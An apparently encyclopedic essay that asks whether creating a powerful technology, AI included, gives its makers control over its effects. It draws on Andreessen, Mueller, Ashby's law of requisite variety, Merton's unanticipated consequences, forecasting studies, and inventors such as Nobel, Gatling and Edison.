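# Whether creating a powerful technology implies control over its effects

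## The claim that makers control what they make

Many people infer that because people build technologies, people also control what technologies do to the world. In recent years this inference has come up most often in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), though it is usually worded to cover every technology. It matters most for powerful technologies, such as electricity, the motor car and nuclear weapons. "Powerful" here means able to cause large effects, whether or not anyone directs those effects. A technology's maker is the person, firm or state that first creates it.

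The worry that makers can lose control of what they make is old. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, traces the theme of technology out of control through several centuries of writing and retells a famous version, Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". An apprentice enchants a broom to do the chores, cannot make it stop, chops it in half and then has two working brooms to stop. Such stories don't establish whether people control the real technologies they create, and some who believe that creating a technology implies control over it blame the stories for stirring up fear where people should reason.

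### The inference and its defenders

Written out in steps, the inference runs as follows.

1. People design, build and own every technology.
2. A technology has no aims of its own, so whatever it does results from choices that people made.
3. People control whatever results from their own choices.
4. Therefore people control the effects of every technology.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known recent version of this claim in an essay on the firm's website. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) covered the essay on 6 June 2023, the day it appeared. Andreessen describes AI as math, code and computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that animals got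 their drives from billions of years of evolution, that software has gone through nothing comparable, and that a machine will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that people control AI "like any other technology", which extends his claim to technology in general.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had reached a similar position by another route in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling* (December 2017). He points out that people flew to the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without anything now called AI or machine learning, and that engineers could build swarms of killer drones the same way. A ban on AI in weapons would therefore change nothing, he argues, and anyone who dislikes what such weapons do should work to ban that conduct. The goal of the person using the tool is what counts, since other tools would serve the same goal. Brooks also challenges people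 who want laws to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently and explain how that would make the world safer. His low estimate of machine learning fitted the systems of 2017, but later systems have far exceeded it. His point about substitutes still holds, but only where an older tool could do the same job.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, offers the most developed account of the three. Writing for the Internet Governance Project in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, Mueller argues that machines have no values until people supply them. They depend on people for energy, materials and code, and they have an off switch. To act against its program, a machine would have to be alive in the sense of preserving and reproducing itself without human help. Mueller then distinguishes three kinds of control:

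- First-order control belongs to a single person or machine, such as a person who eats when hungry or a missile that homes in on the target its user chose.
- Second-order control arises among many independent actors, whose dealings with one another produce prices, laws, languages and institutions that coordinate them all.
- Third-order control is public policy, the collective attempt to change results that enough people dislike.

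Mueller cites nuclear weapons as evidence that third-order control can work. Treaties and political institutions have so far contained these weapons, which he considers far more dangerous than AI.

This is a serious argument, because if a technology has no will of its own, nobody has to outwit it, and people who object to an effect can target the human conduct behind it. The weak point is step 3. Every traffic jam results entirely from drivers' choices, yet no driver controls it, and drivers as a group don't control it either unless they have some means of acting together. Mueller concedes this in describing second-order control as a human kind of control that is "not in the direct control of any one of us".

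Step 3 can fail even when there is only one maker. Elkus recounts an argument by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), that a program can learn to beat the person who wrote it at a game, even though all its abilities derive from that person. This is possible if the game has knowable legal moves and a clear measure of better and worse play, and the program can adjust its moves to score higher.

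Andreessen's point about the toaster therefore shows less than it seems to. If AI has no will, it isn't competing with people for control over its effects, but it does not follow that anyone controls them.

### Two senses of "powerful"

The inference is appealing partly because the word "powerful" is ambiguous. It can mean that a technology has large effects or that it gives someone power over outcomes. Someone who dislodges a boulder at the top of a hill causes a large effect but has almost no control over where it lands. Two comparisons common in this debate differ in this respect, since a telescope extends what its user can do, while heroin affects its user greatly but does very little to extend what they can do.

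One argument for this claim is that AI is a powerful technology and whoever holds something powerful has power, so the builders of AI will have power over what it does. The first premise is true if "powerful" means having large effects, but the second is plausible only if it means giving power to the holder. The conclusion doesn't follow because the argument relies on both meanings.

Both meanings occur in the a16z essay. Andreessen describes the size of AI's effects when he ranks it with electricity and microchips. Later he writes that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in bad hands "make it powerful in the hands of good guys", which is a claim about what its holders can do. Both claims may be true, but the second needs its own evidence. Brooks mostly means the second, since he complains that AI gives nobody "a particular leg up". Pessimists can make the same mistake in the other direction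 if they infer from large effects alone that the technology will take power for itself.

### Which people, and control of what

Andreessen's phrase uses the word "people" four times, but not for the same people each time. Engineers and firms make a technology, shareholders or states own it, customers use it, and society lives with the results. Even if one of these groups controls the technology, another may have no control over it.

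Other parts of the same essay count against control by makers. Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to the whole world, so every new technology spreads until nearly everyone has it. He says that the AI cat is "already out of the bag" and that only a monstrous world government could stop AI from being everywhere. If so, the firms that first built AI cannot decide what becomes of it. That leaves control by society, for which Andreessen relies on existing criminal law and the defensive use of AI. This position is coherent, but it is a claim about control by courts, police and defenders rather than by makers.

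Elkus shows how far removed a technology's makers can be from its users. He retells a security writer's story about Jessica, a teenager with a hand-me-down laptop, no money for protective software and no time to learn the free alternatives. Attackers take over the laptop and record her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. The computer security field developed around protecting military and industrial organisations from well-funded spies, and the tools it produced were too complicated for someone like her. Elkus also cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that people cannot tell what a technology will do from knowing where it came from. Armies and bureaucracies shaped the early computer, and hippies later used it for their own purposes.

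Control also differs from causation and influence, which people often take as signs of it. Someone can cause an effect without controlling it, as in the boulder example. Influence makes some outcomes more likely without settling which one occurs. A carmaker that fits better brakes influences the number of road deaths but cannot choose that number.

The third is responsibility. Mueller discusses drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 and, according to a United Nations report, needed no data link to an operator. He concludes that such weapons do not eliminate human control or responsibility, because people built the machinery and defined its targets. He is persuasive about responsibility. But he also allows that an autonomous weapon can get out of control and kill people unintentionally, as a train or a car can, and that stored human intelligence, like stored energy, can "get out of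 our control". In those cases people remain responsible for something they were not controlling, like the owner of a dog that slips its lead and bites a stranger.

### What being in control requires

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they won by luck and could not repeat the win at will.

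On this definition, commanding a device matters only as a means to getting what one wants. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so stays hungry. A firm could likewise have perfect command of every machine it sells but no control over how a million buyers' use of them affects a city. Controlling a technology's effects therefore means being able to bring about whichever outcome one chooses from a range, despite disturbances.

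Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. The controller must be able to set goals and change them. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as when a thermostat reads a room's temperature and switches on the heating. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever pushes it off course, and its parts must not work against one another. The first requirement is easy for one person to meet but hard for humanity, because a group must choose a goal together before it can pursue it.

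Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who is meant and at what level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its driver controls how the truck takes a corner. Nobody has absolute control, because no loop is free of faults and no system can meet every disturbance. Some social theorists go further, including Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss. They hold that an outsider can only disturb a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that their own definition of control nearly covers the methods these critics recommend instead, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions. The reply seems right, but the control it defends is partial and indirect.

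In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the requirement of enough capacity an exact form, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different states or moves available. In the table below, each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell gives the outcome.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | fair | good | poor |
| Disturbance 2 | good | poor | fair |
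| Disturbance 3 | poor | fair | good |

The regulator is whoever or whatever chooses the response. If it sees the disturbance before choosing, it can always get "good" by answering 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C. It could also get "fair" or "poor" every time, so its control is complete. Without response C, it can no longer get "good" when disturbance 3 arrives.

Now suppose there are 100 kinds of disturbance and 10 possible responses, and suppose, as in the table, that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Any one outcome then appears at most 10 times in the whole table, once per response, so it can cover at most 10 disturbances. Covering all 100 takes at least 10 different outcomes. However cleverly the regulator plays, it cannot hold the result to fewer than 10 kinds. In general:

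number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 20 responses the minimum falls to 5 outcomes, and the regulator would need 100 responses to hold the result to a single outcome. Even 100 may not be enough, because the right outcome may not be in the right cells.

The argument depends heavily on the rule about columns, which is that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the regulator always gives the same response. Often they do not. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blow to the same harmless result without any response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* raises this objection and gives the example of a bacterium, which has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. A maker can likewise design a product so that most kinds of misuse end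 harmlessly, as with a fuse.

Where no such design exists, a lone maker is at a disadvantage, because the buyers of a widespread technology can put it to more uses than the maker has ways to respond. Society has many more possible responses, but Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts as control. For example, the power to ban a product gives a government no control if the government will never use it.

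### A universal claim and a tendency claim

On one reading, "makers control what they make" means that creating a technology always brings control over its effects. One clear case of a maker who wanted one outcome, tried to secure it, and got a substantially different one would refute this claim, however many other technologies turned out as intended. A defender might answer that the maker could have controlled the effects but failed to. But if that answer is always available, no case could count against the claim. Andreessen's question to people who fear AI, "What would falsify the hypothesis?", is fair and applies equally to him.

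As a tendency claim, the sentence means only that creating a technology usually brings control over its effects. One counterexample does not refute this. Testing it requires a fair sample of technologies, ideally chosen by someone who did not yet know how the cases turned out. If most makers in the sample failed to get the effects they aimed at, that would count strongly against the claim.

Such a sample is hard to find. People remember disasters, so a list from memory will contain too many of them. Andreessen's list of technologies that once caused panic (electric lighting, cars, radio, the internet) has the opposite bias, because it consists of technologies that caught on and that most people now value. He grants that many new technologies have also led to bad outcomes. The list can help show whether the results were good, but not whether anyone chose them. An average over all technologies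 would also be a poor guide to the powerful ones, because a single failure among them could do more harm than a thousand successes with minor technologies could make up for.

### Five conditions for control over effects

What control requires in general can be turned into five conditions on a maker and a technology.

1. The maker can foresee the technology's effects well enough to choose among them. Someone who cannot tell which design leads to which result has no real choice to make.
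2. The maker keeps hold of the technology. Once others can produce it or alter it, the maker's decisions no longer reach every copy.
3. Rivals show restraint. A maker who holds back has little effect on the outcome if a competitor goes ahead with the same thing.
4. People can change course later, after the technology has spread and its effects have become visible.
5. The technology does not act by itself. One that does can produce new disturbances of its own, and may adapt to whatever people do in response.

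Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. A thermostat works well without foresight because it corrects its errors within minutes. A maker who will have no chance to correct errors needs far better foresight. Society can sometimes meet a condition that the maker cannot, and Mueller uses the example of nuclear treaties to argue this about the third and fourth conditions. Both he and Andreessen rely most on the argument that machines have no aims, which concerns only the fifth.

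## Foreseeing what a technology will do

In Ashby's table, the regulator could always get "good" because it knew what every cell held. If the entries were hidden, it would still have three responses and see each disturbance coming, but it would have to guess, and a guess would give "good" only one time in three. Its successes would be luck, and so would those of a maker who cannot tell what a design will lead to.

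To choose between two designs, a maker has to know how their results would differ, which takes a separate forecast for each. Forecasting something that will happen with either design doesn't help the maker choose. Partial foresight still gives some control, because someone who can identify the worst of ten designs can avoid it even if they cannot rank the other nine.

### Merton's five causes

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an article that named five reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. He was writing about social action in general, but the history of technology has examples of each.

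Ignorance is the simplest reason people fail to foresee what a technology will do. Sometimes nobody has the relevant facts, and sometimes finding them would take more time than the person has. In 1833 the French chemist Henri Braconnot made what is now called nitrocellulose by combining nitric acid with starch and wood. According to Sachs (2024), in *Between Research and Responsibility*, Braconnot noted that it caught fire quickly and tried to make coatings and films from it, but did not realise that it could explode. In 1846 Christian Schönbein made a version from cotton and told other scientists that it was more destructive than gunpowder.

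Error means misjudging available facts. Merton stressed habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. Early in the First World War, machine guns were already known, but military thinking had not adapted to them, and generals ordered frontal attacks on strongly held machine-gun positions. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* calls these attacks "senseless and hopeless".

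Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the near result so badly that they do not consider what comes after it. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger Dynomight, describes a German rocket club founded in 1927 by people who dreamed of space travel. Short of money in the Depression, the club gave the army a demonstration launch in 1932. The launch failed, but the army still offered a contract. The members turned it down after a fierce debate, but the demonstration had shown the army whom to hire, and it recruited several of the best of them, starting with Wernher von Braun. By 1944 V-2 rockets were falling on London and Antwerp.

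Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act on them without weighing the results. Merton's example was the Protestant duty to work hard and live thriftily. Following it made believers rich, which weakened the duty. Among scientists and engineers, the value is often curiosity. Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, worked on munitions later in life. Dynomight reports that he called them "rather fiendish" but "so interesting as purely theoretical problems".

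A public prediction can defeat itself by changing what people do. Richard Gatling patented the first practical machine gun in 1862. In 1863 sales material quoted by HistoryNet, he claimed that no troops could withstand it because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". Any government that believed this had a strong reason to buy the gun, and once both sides owned it, the inequality was gone. Gatling's customers later included Russia and Turkey, which went to war with each other in 1877.

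### What Gatling, Nobel and Edison expected

Gatling is better known for a different prediction, that his gun would save lives by making armies smaller. Dynomight dates the quotation to 1861, but it comes from a letter Gatling wrote to Elizabeth Jarvis on 15 June 1877, printed in *The Gatling Gun* (2018). In it he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and seeing the wounded, sick and dead come back, most of the dead having died of sickness rather than in battle. He wrote that it had occurred to him that a gun with which one man could do the work of a hundred "would, to a great extent, supersede the necessity of large armies". He was recalling this sixteen years later, after growing rich from the gun. In February 1864, during the war, he had recommended it to President Lincoln as "just the thing needed to aid in crushing the present rebellion". It is therefore uncertain whether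 he expected smaller armies when he designed it.

If he did, he was wrong. The armies of the First World War were the largest the world had seen, and they fought with automatic machine guns, which had replaced his hand-cranked one. His reasoning assumed that a general wants a fixed amount of firepower and will send home any men not needed to produce it. But a general who wants to beat an opponent keeps the hundred men and gives them machine guns as well. Gatling died in 1903, before that war, but HistoryNet reports that he sometimes regretted the invention because it had not deterred war.

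Nobel's prediction is harder to judge. According to the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, he wished for a substance or machine so devastating that wars would become impossible. He later told a friend that once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, civilised nations would probably "recoil with horror and disband their troops". Dynamite was never nearly that destructive, and Nobel eventually decided that explosives were too limited. He thought war would have to be as deadly for civilians at home as for soldiers, and he looked to bacteriology for the weapon. Nuclear weapons have since come close to what he described. The states that own them have so far avoided all-out war with one another, but they have not disbanded their troops.

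Nobel had thought about the military effects of his work for years and had convinced himself that they would be good, so his failure was closer to Merton's error than to ignorance. In a popular story, he learned what he had done only when his brother Ludvig died in 1888. A French paper supposedly mistook Ludvig for him and ran the headline "The Merchant of Death is Dead", and the shock led him to found his prizes. Sachs traces the story to a 1959 biography by Nicholas Halasz and reports that nobody has found the original article. *Le Figaro* did print a milder premature notice, which described Nobel as a man who "can not very easily pass for a benefactor of humanity". Sachs thinks that years of correspondence with von Suttner explain the peace prize better. The story has no good support for now, but the article might still turn up, since Sachs relies partly on a blog and a question-and-answer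 site for the newspaper evidence.

Thomas Edison left the clearest record of the three because he published his expectations at the time. *The Phonograph and its Future*, his 1878 article for the *North American Review*, listed uses for his new sound recorder: letters and other dictation, books read aloud for the blind and the sick, language and elocution lessons, music, the last words of dying relatives, talking dolls and clocks, advertising, the speeches of great men, and a record of telephone calls. Edison wrote that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted" to music, although people sometimes say he failed to think of that use.

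Edison misjudged how much each use would matter. He called dictation the "main utility", designed the machine for it, and dismissed the loss of sound quality as "a non-essential", which may be true for a business letter but not for a song. *From Talking Machines to Music Machines* recounts that the early recordings were fragile and hard to understand, sales were low, and Edison turned to other work. He came back to the phonograph in 1887 with wax cylinders, according to the Library of Congress. A California businessman, Louis Glass, then built a coin-operated version that played music in public places. Sound Beat's *Phonograph History* says that Edison spoke out against this trend, but small cylinder companies pursued it for the money. Entertainment became the most lucrative use of early recording, according to the library of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Edison had acknowledged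 that nobody could yet say where the phonograph's uses would end, since "to-morrow a trifle may extend it almost indefinitely".

### The measured record

Writers retell these three stories because they are ironic, so the stories cannot show how often inventors foresee what their inventions will do. Measuring that requires scoring a whole list of forecasts, including the dull ones.

The best-known list of technology forecasts appeared in 1967 in *The Year 2000*, by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades, which the paper counted as accurate.

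Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds from five to one against to five to one on, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reasons that they must have given each item on the main list a chance of more than 83%. If so, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were.

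According to Albright, forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave their highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence. Albright explains the difference by the steady trend in computing, where capability rose while costs fell, and falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Forecasters could extend that trend, but they had nothing similar to work from for hibernation.

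Later work partly supports this. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the researchers could not tell why from the data. Events came later than predicted about as often as they came earlier.

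Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on longer horizons, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that it was hard to learn much from the results, mainly because of flaws in the original forecasts. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few of their forecasts can be compared with a simple method such as extending a trend. Muehlhauser therefore considers it an open question whether forecasting ten or more years ahead is feasible.

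Most of the items on Kahn and Wiener's list are inventions, but control over effects depends on foreseeing effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made about both in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise in the particular subject made no difference, and general technical expertise helped only slightly at best. This is evidence against the idea that understanding a machine gives its makers special insight into its consequences.

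Inventions are easier to foresee than their effects because an invention has to succeed only once, somewhere, and engineers can often calculate what physics allows. Its effects depend on what millions of people decide to do with it, how it interacts with other inventions, and how people react to one another's use of it. Edison could test whether a phonograph would reproduce a song, but no experiment in his laboratory could have shown him that strangers would queue up with coins to hear it.

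H. G. Wells is the best counterexample. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80% of the dozens of predictions in Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. They included social effects, such as the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington into one urban region, so this kind of foresight is possible. But "partly right" is a generous standard, and people still read Wells's predictions largely because so many came true. Readers in 1901 had no reliable way to know that he would be more accurate than other forecasters.

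### Months and decades

AI systems have been catching up with skilled human forecasters at predicting events in the near future. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions about events in the coming months, and the professionals' lead has shrunk.

Such contests provide little evidence of how well people can foresee effects decades ahead. Muehlhauser makes this point about the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which most questions concerned events one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005, covered longer periods, but only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due by then. Experts' accuracy in that study moved towards chance for forecasts about three to five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing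 others cite the result.

Long forecasts are also harder because they often depend on a chain of developments. Suppose an effect requires ten developments in a row, each 90% likely once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the effect will probably not occur even though a forecaster would be right to be confident about each step.

Contest organisers also supply the questions and the possible answers. The maker of a technology has to think of the questions first, and the most important effect may be one that nobody has thought to ask about. Contestants who learn their scores within months can improve, while someone forecasting thirty years ahead may never get a second try.

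### Noticing and responding instead

Someone who believes that makers control the effects of their technology could accept all of this and answer that makers do not need to predict those effects, because they can release the technology, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong.

Nobel's explosives business is a good example of an inventor making a dangerous technology safer. He began with nitroglycerin, a liquid so unstable that it often exploded by accident. In 1864 his factory exploded and killed his brother Emil. The authorities barred him from experimenting inside the city, so he moved his work to a barge on a lake. Sachs lists further accidents in New York, Panama, San Francisco, Australia, Germany and Belgium. Nobel found that soaking the liquid into kieselguhr, a soft, porous earth, produced a solid that people could carry safely, and he patented it as dynamite in 1867. He made 11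 tons that year and 3,120 tons in 1874.

Several things helped him. The explosions were obvious, and nobody doubted what had caused them. The accidents frightened customers and killed a member of his family, so he had strong reasons to act. He still ran the factories, so he could get a better recipe to buyers. Each accident, however terrible, also left time to prevent the next.

Edison could correct his mistake about dictation for similar reasons. Poor sales hurt his own business, and he changed course when musical cylinders sold well. Losing money is a much weaker signal when the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product.

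Nobel had no comparable remedy for the use of dynamite as a weapon. Dynomight writes that the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago disturbed him, but he could not solve this problem with a new recipe. The force that breaks rock for a tunnel also kills people, and the change that made dynamite safe to carry helped bombers as well as miners.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. Suppose a product causes a disease that takes ten years to appear, and the number of units in use doubles every year. When the first users fall ill, about 1,000 times as many units will be in use as when they started, and many later users will already have had a harmful dose. Lead from petrol, for example, built up in people's bodies for decades. By the time such harm is evident, industries and habits have often formed around the product. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma.

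Fixing problems after they occur also assumes that the first failure leaves someone able to fix them. This is true of small, isolated accidents, but not of a nuclear war or the extinction of a species. In those cases people have to rely on what they can foresee, which is sometimes a lot. The Franck report forecast a nuclear arms race in June 1945, a month before the first test explosion. The forecast did not depend on knowing which countries would build bombs, or when.

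Makers who watch for problems and respond to them need less foresight, but they still need some. They can discover many details through use, provided they know roughly which mistakes they could not repair and proceed slowly where those mistakes are possible. They also have to decide in advance what to measure, since slow or scattered harm is easy to miss if nobody is looking for it.

Even a maker who foresees the danger may be unable to prevent it. Ascanio Sobrero, the Italian chemist who first made nitroglycerin, judged it too destructive for practical use and kept it secret for more than a year. But Schönbein's work on guncotton had drawn other chemists to the same kind of reaction, and Sobrero knew he could not hide the discovery forever. He published in 1847, and in 1863 Nobel found a reliable way to detonate nitroglycerin.

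## How a technology leaves its maker's hands

A maker can lose control of a technology because someone else invents it independently, which was the risk Sobrero faced. Others can also copy it, and a state or a firm can take it over.

### Independent invention

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the same office. Had Bell decided the day before that telephones would do more harm than good and burned his papers, the world would still have had telephones, though someone else would have held the patent and the design might have been different.

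In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including photography, the telegraph and the sewing machine. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that writers had been pointing out such cases for at least a century and a half. Most had concluded that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem, but Merton complained that hardly anyone had taken the idea further.

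The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. His examples include the steamboat, for which one history names eight inventors, and the telegraph. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph so close together that none could have copied the others. Lemley reasons that inventors draw on the same knowledge, respond to the same demand, and face the same changes in supply at the same time. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper, for example, many people would think of making portable versions of things that had needed a wall socket.

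How common simultaneous invention looks depends on what counts as the same invention. IPBiz's *Do simultaneous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley treats rival inventors as interchangeable when they had not invented the same thing. William Sawyer and Albon Man, for example, patented an incandescent lamp before Edison, whose contribution, on Lemley's account, was a bamboo filament that worked better than their carbonised paper. Several people invented a glass vessel with a glowing conductor inside, but fewer invented a lamp worth buying. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. They were also generous about dates, pairing Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with its rediscovery in 1900.

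Some critics also dispute the history. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) argues that Lemley gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. Lemley uses these stories to argue for changes in patent law, so both sides also have a stake in what the law should be.

Even an accurate list of independent discoveries of the same thing cannot show how often they happen. Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?* and collects studies that start from a whole population of ideas. Brian Potter took a similar approach to major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), checking about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for other inventors. His results differ enormously from those Clancy collects.

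| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Someone else described a plausible design, made a serious attempt, or succeeded | 55% |
| The same inventions | Someone else succeeded or nearly succeeded | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked independently on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| US patents applied for in 1996–2012 | The patent office ruled in a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

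Potter's explanation is that important problems attract many people, and most patents don't concern important problems. If so, the high figures are the relevant ones for powerful technologies. His sample is also fairer than a list of coincidences, because Wikipedia's editors chose the inventions for their importance, not for having several inventors. Potter still had to make many judgement calls, and he could not always tell whether two efforts were independent. For instance, Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about an earlier Russian electric tram, but nobody knows whether it gave him the idea for his own.

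Ideas that few people are pursuing can stay with their discoverer much longer. Clancy puts the chance that someone else will publish a typical scientific result at 2 to 3% during the life of a project. If a project takes a year and the same chance applies every year afterwards, the chance that nobody else publishes the result within 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). The Cold War provides some evidence that such gaps occur. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet scientists had done extensive work on problems of that kind.

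Merton also warned about calling discoveries "inevitable". Histories record the people who made a discovery but usually not those who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many people have to try before success becomes likely. A problem that attracts only one or two may go unsolved for a long time. But a maker who tries to withhold a technology that many others are looking for can expect at most to delay it.

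### Copying

Copying is usually easier than inventing because the copier already knows that the invention works and often has an example to examine. According to Potter, Thomas Hancock apparently began developing his process for vulcanising rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in the 1790s but could not stop others from building it, and he told a friend that he had no hope of getting justice from a Georgia court.

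Patents can slow copying and give a maker real power for a while. Lemley says the Wright brothers' lawsuits delayed competing aircraft by more than a decade. By contrast, Watt's patent let him control his own steam engine for years but not steam power as a whole, because it drove other engineers to look for designs it did not cover. Lemley writes that one of these designs finally made steam engines practical.

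The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society. When a new method lowers the cost of making something, buyers get the full benefit if prices fall as far as costs do. If prices fall by less, the producer keeps the difference as extra profit. Nordhaus derived equations linking productivity growth to these extra profits and fitted them to data for US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

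That figure follows from innovators keeping about 7% of the value at first and their extra profit then shrinking by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. At that rate, their share falls to about 2.3% after five years and below 1% after ten. A later version of the paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value.

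The estimate measures money, which isn't the same as control, since a firm could earn little from a technology and still decide who may use it, or earn a lot without being able to restrict its use. It also averages over all productivity growth, most of which comes from small improvements. But the rapid decline in profits is what one would expect if most innovators soon lose the power to exclude others, and a maker without that power cannot impose conditions on how people use the technology.

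AI models are unusually easy to copy. Training one is expensive, but the result is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these "open-weight" models trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and others can retrain the model to remove whatever restrictions the developer built into it.

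Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully prevent copying, because customers still see the model's answers. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but some forbid customers from doing it to build a competitor. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, and by 2026 the American and Chinese governments were in dispute over the practice. It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped the accused companies catch up, because they also do their own research. A developer could prevent outsiders from distilling its model by denying them access, but then the model would have no customers.

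### Takeover

A maker can lose a technology to someone with more money or authority, even if no one else invents or copies it. The German rocket club that turned down an army contract in 1932 got a second offer from the army after Hitler came to power in January 1933. Dynomight reports that the army proposed to absorb the whole club. Members would have had ample funds and modern facilities, but they would have worked in secret, under military command, on weapons rather than space travel. The club's leader, Rudolf Nebel, refused. In 1934 the Gestapo shut the club down, and many members followed von Braun into military work. Willy Ley, one of the founders, forged documents and fled to the United States in 1935.

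When a technology depends on skill, whoever employs the skilled people has it. Nebel could withhold the club's agreement, but the army could do without it by individually hiring people who knew how to build rockets.

Private firms have done the same. In 1895 Francis Jenkins built a film projector that held each picture still for a fraction of a second, which avoided the blur of Edison's earlier machine. Lemley recounts that Jenkins's financial backer stole the prototype from his house and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the "Edison Vitascope". Jenkins sued and got some money, but the public still believed Edison had invented it.

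Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who built airships and aeroplanes in Paris, tried to regain some influence over how aircraft were used after armies had adopted them. Dynomight points out that he had earlier proposed war as the main practical purpose of airships, in a 1904 book that suggested using them for reconnaissance, siege operations and attacks on ships. During the First World War he hoped that a fleet of large aeroplanes could keep European powers away from the Americas. After the war he appealed to the League of Nations to ban aircraft as weapons, and he offered 10,000 francs for the best essay supporting a ban. During the 1932 revolution in Brazil, he saw planes fighting near his home. He asked a friend why he had made an invention that had become "a cursed weapon of war", and he died soon afterwards, perhaps by suicide.

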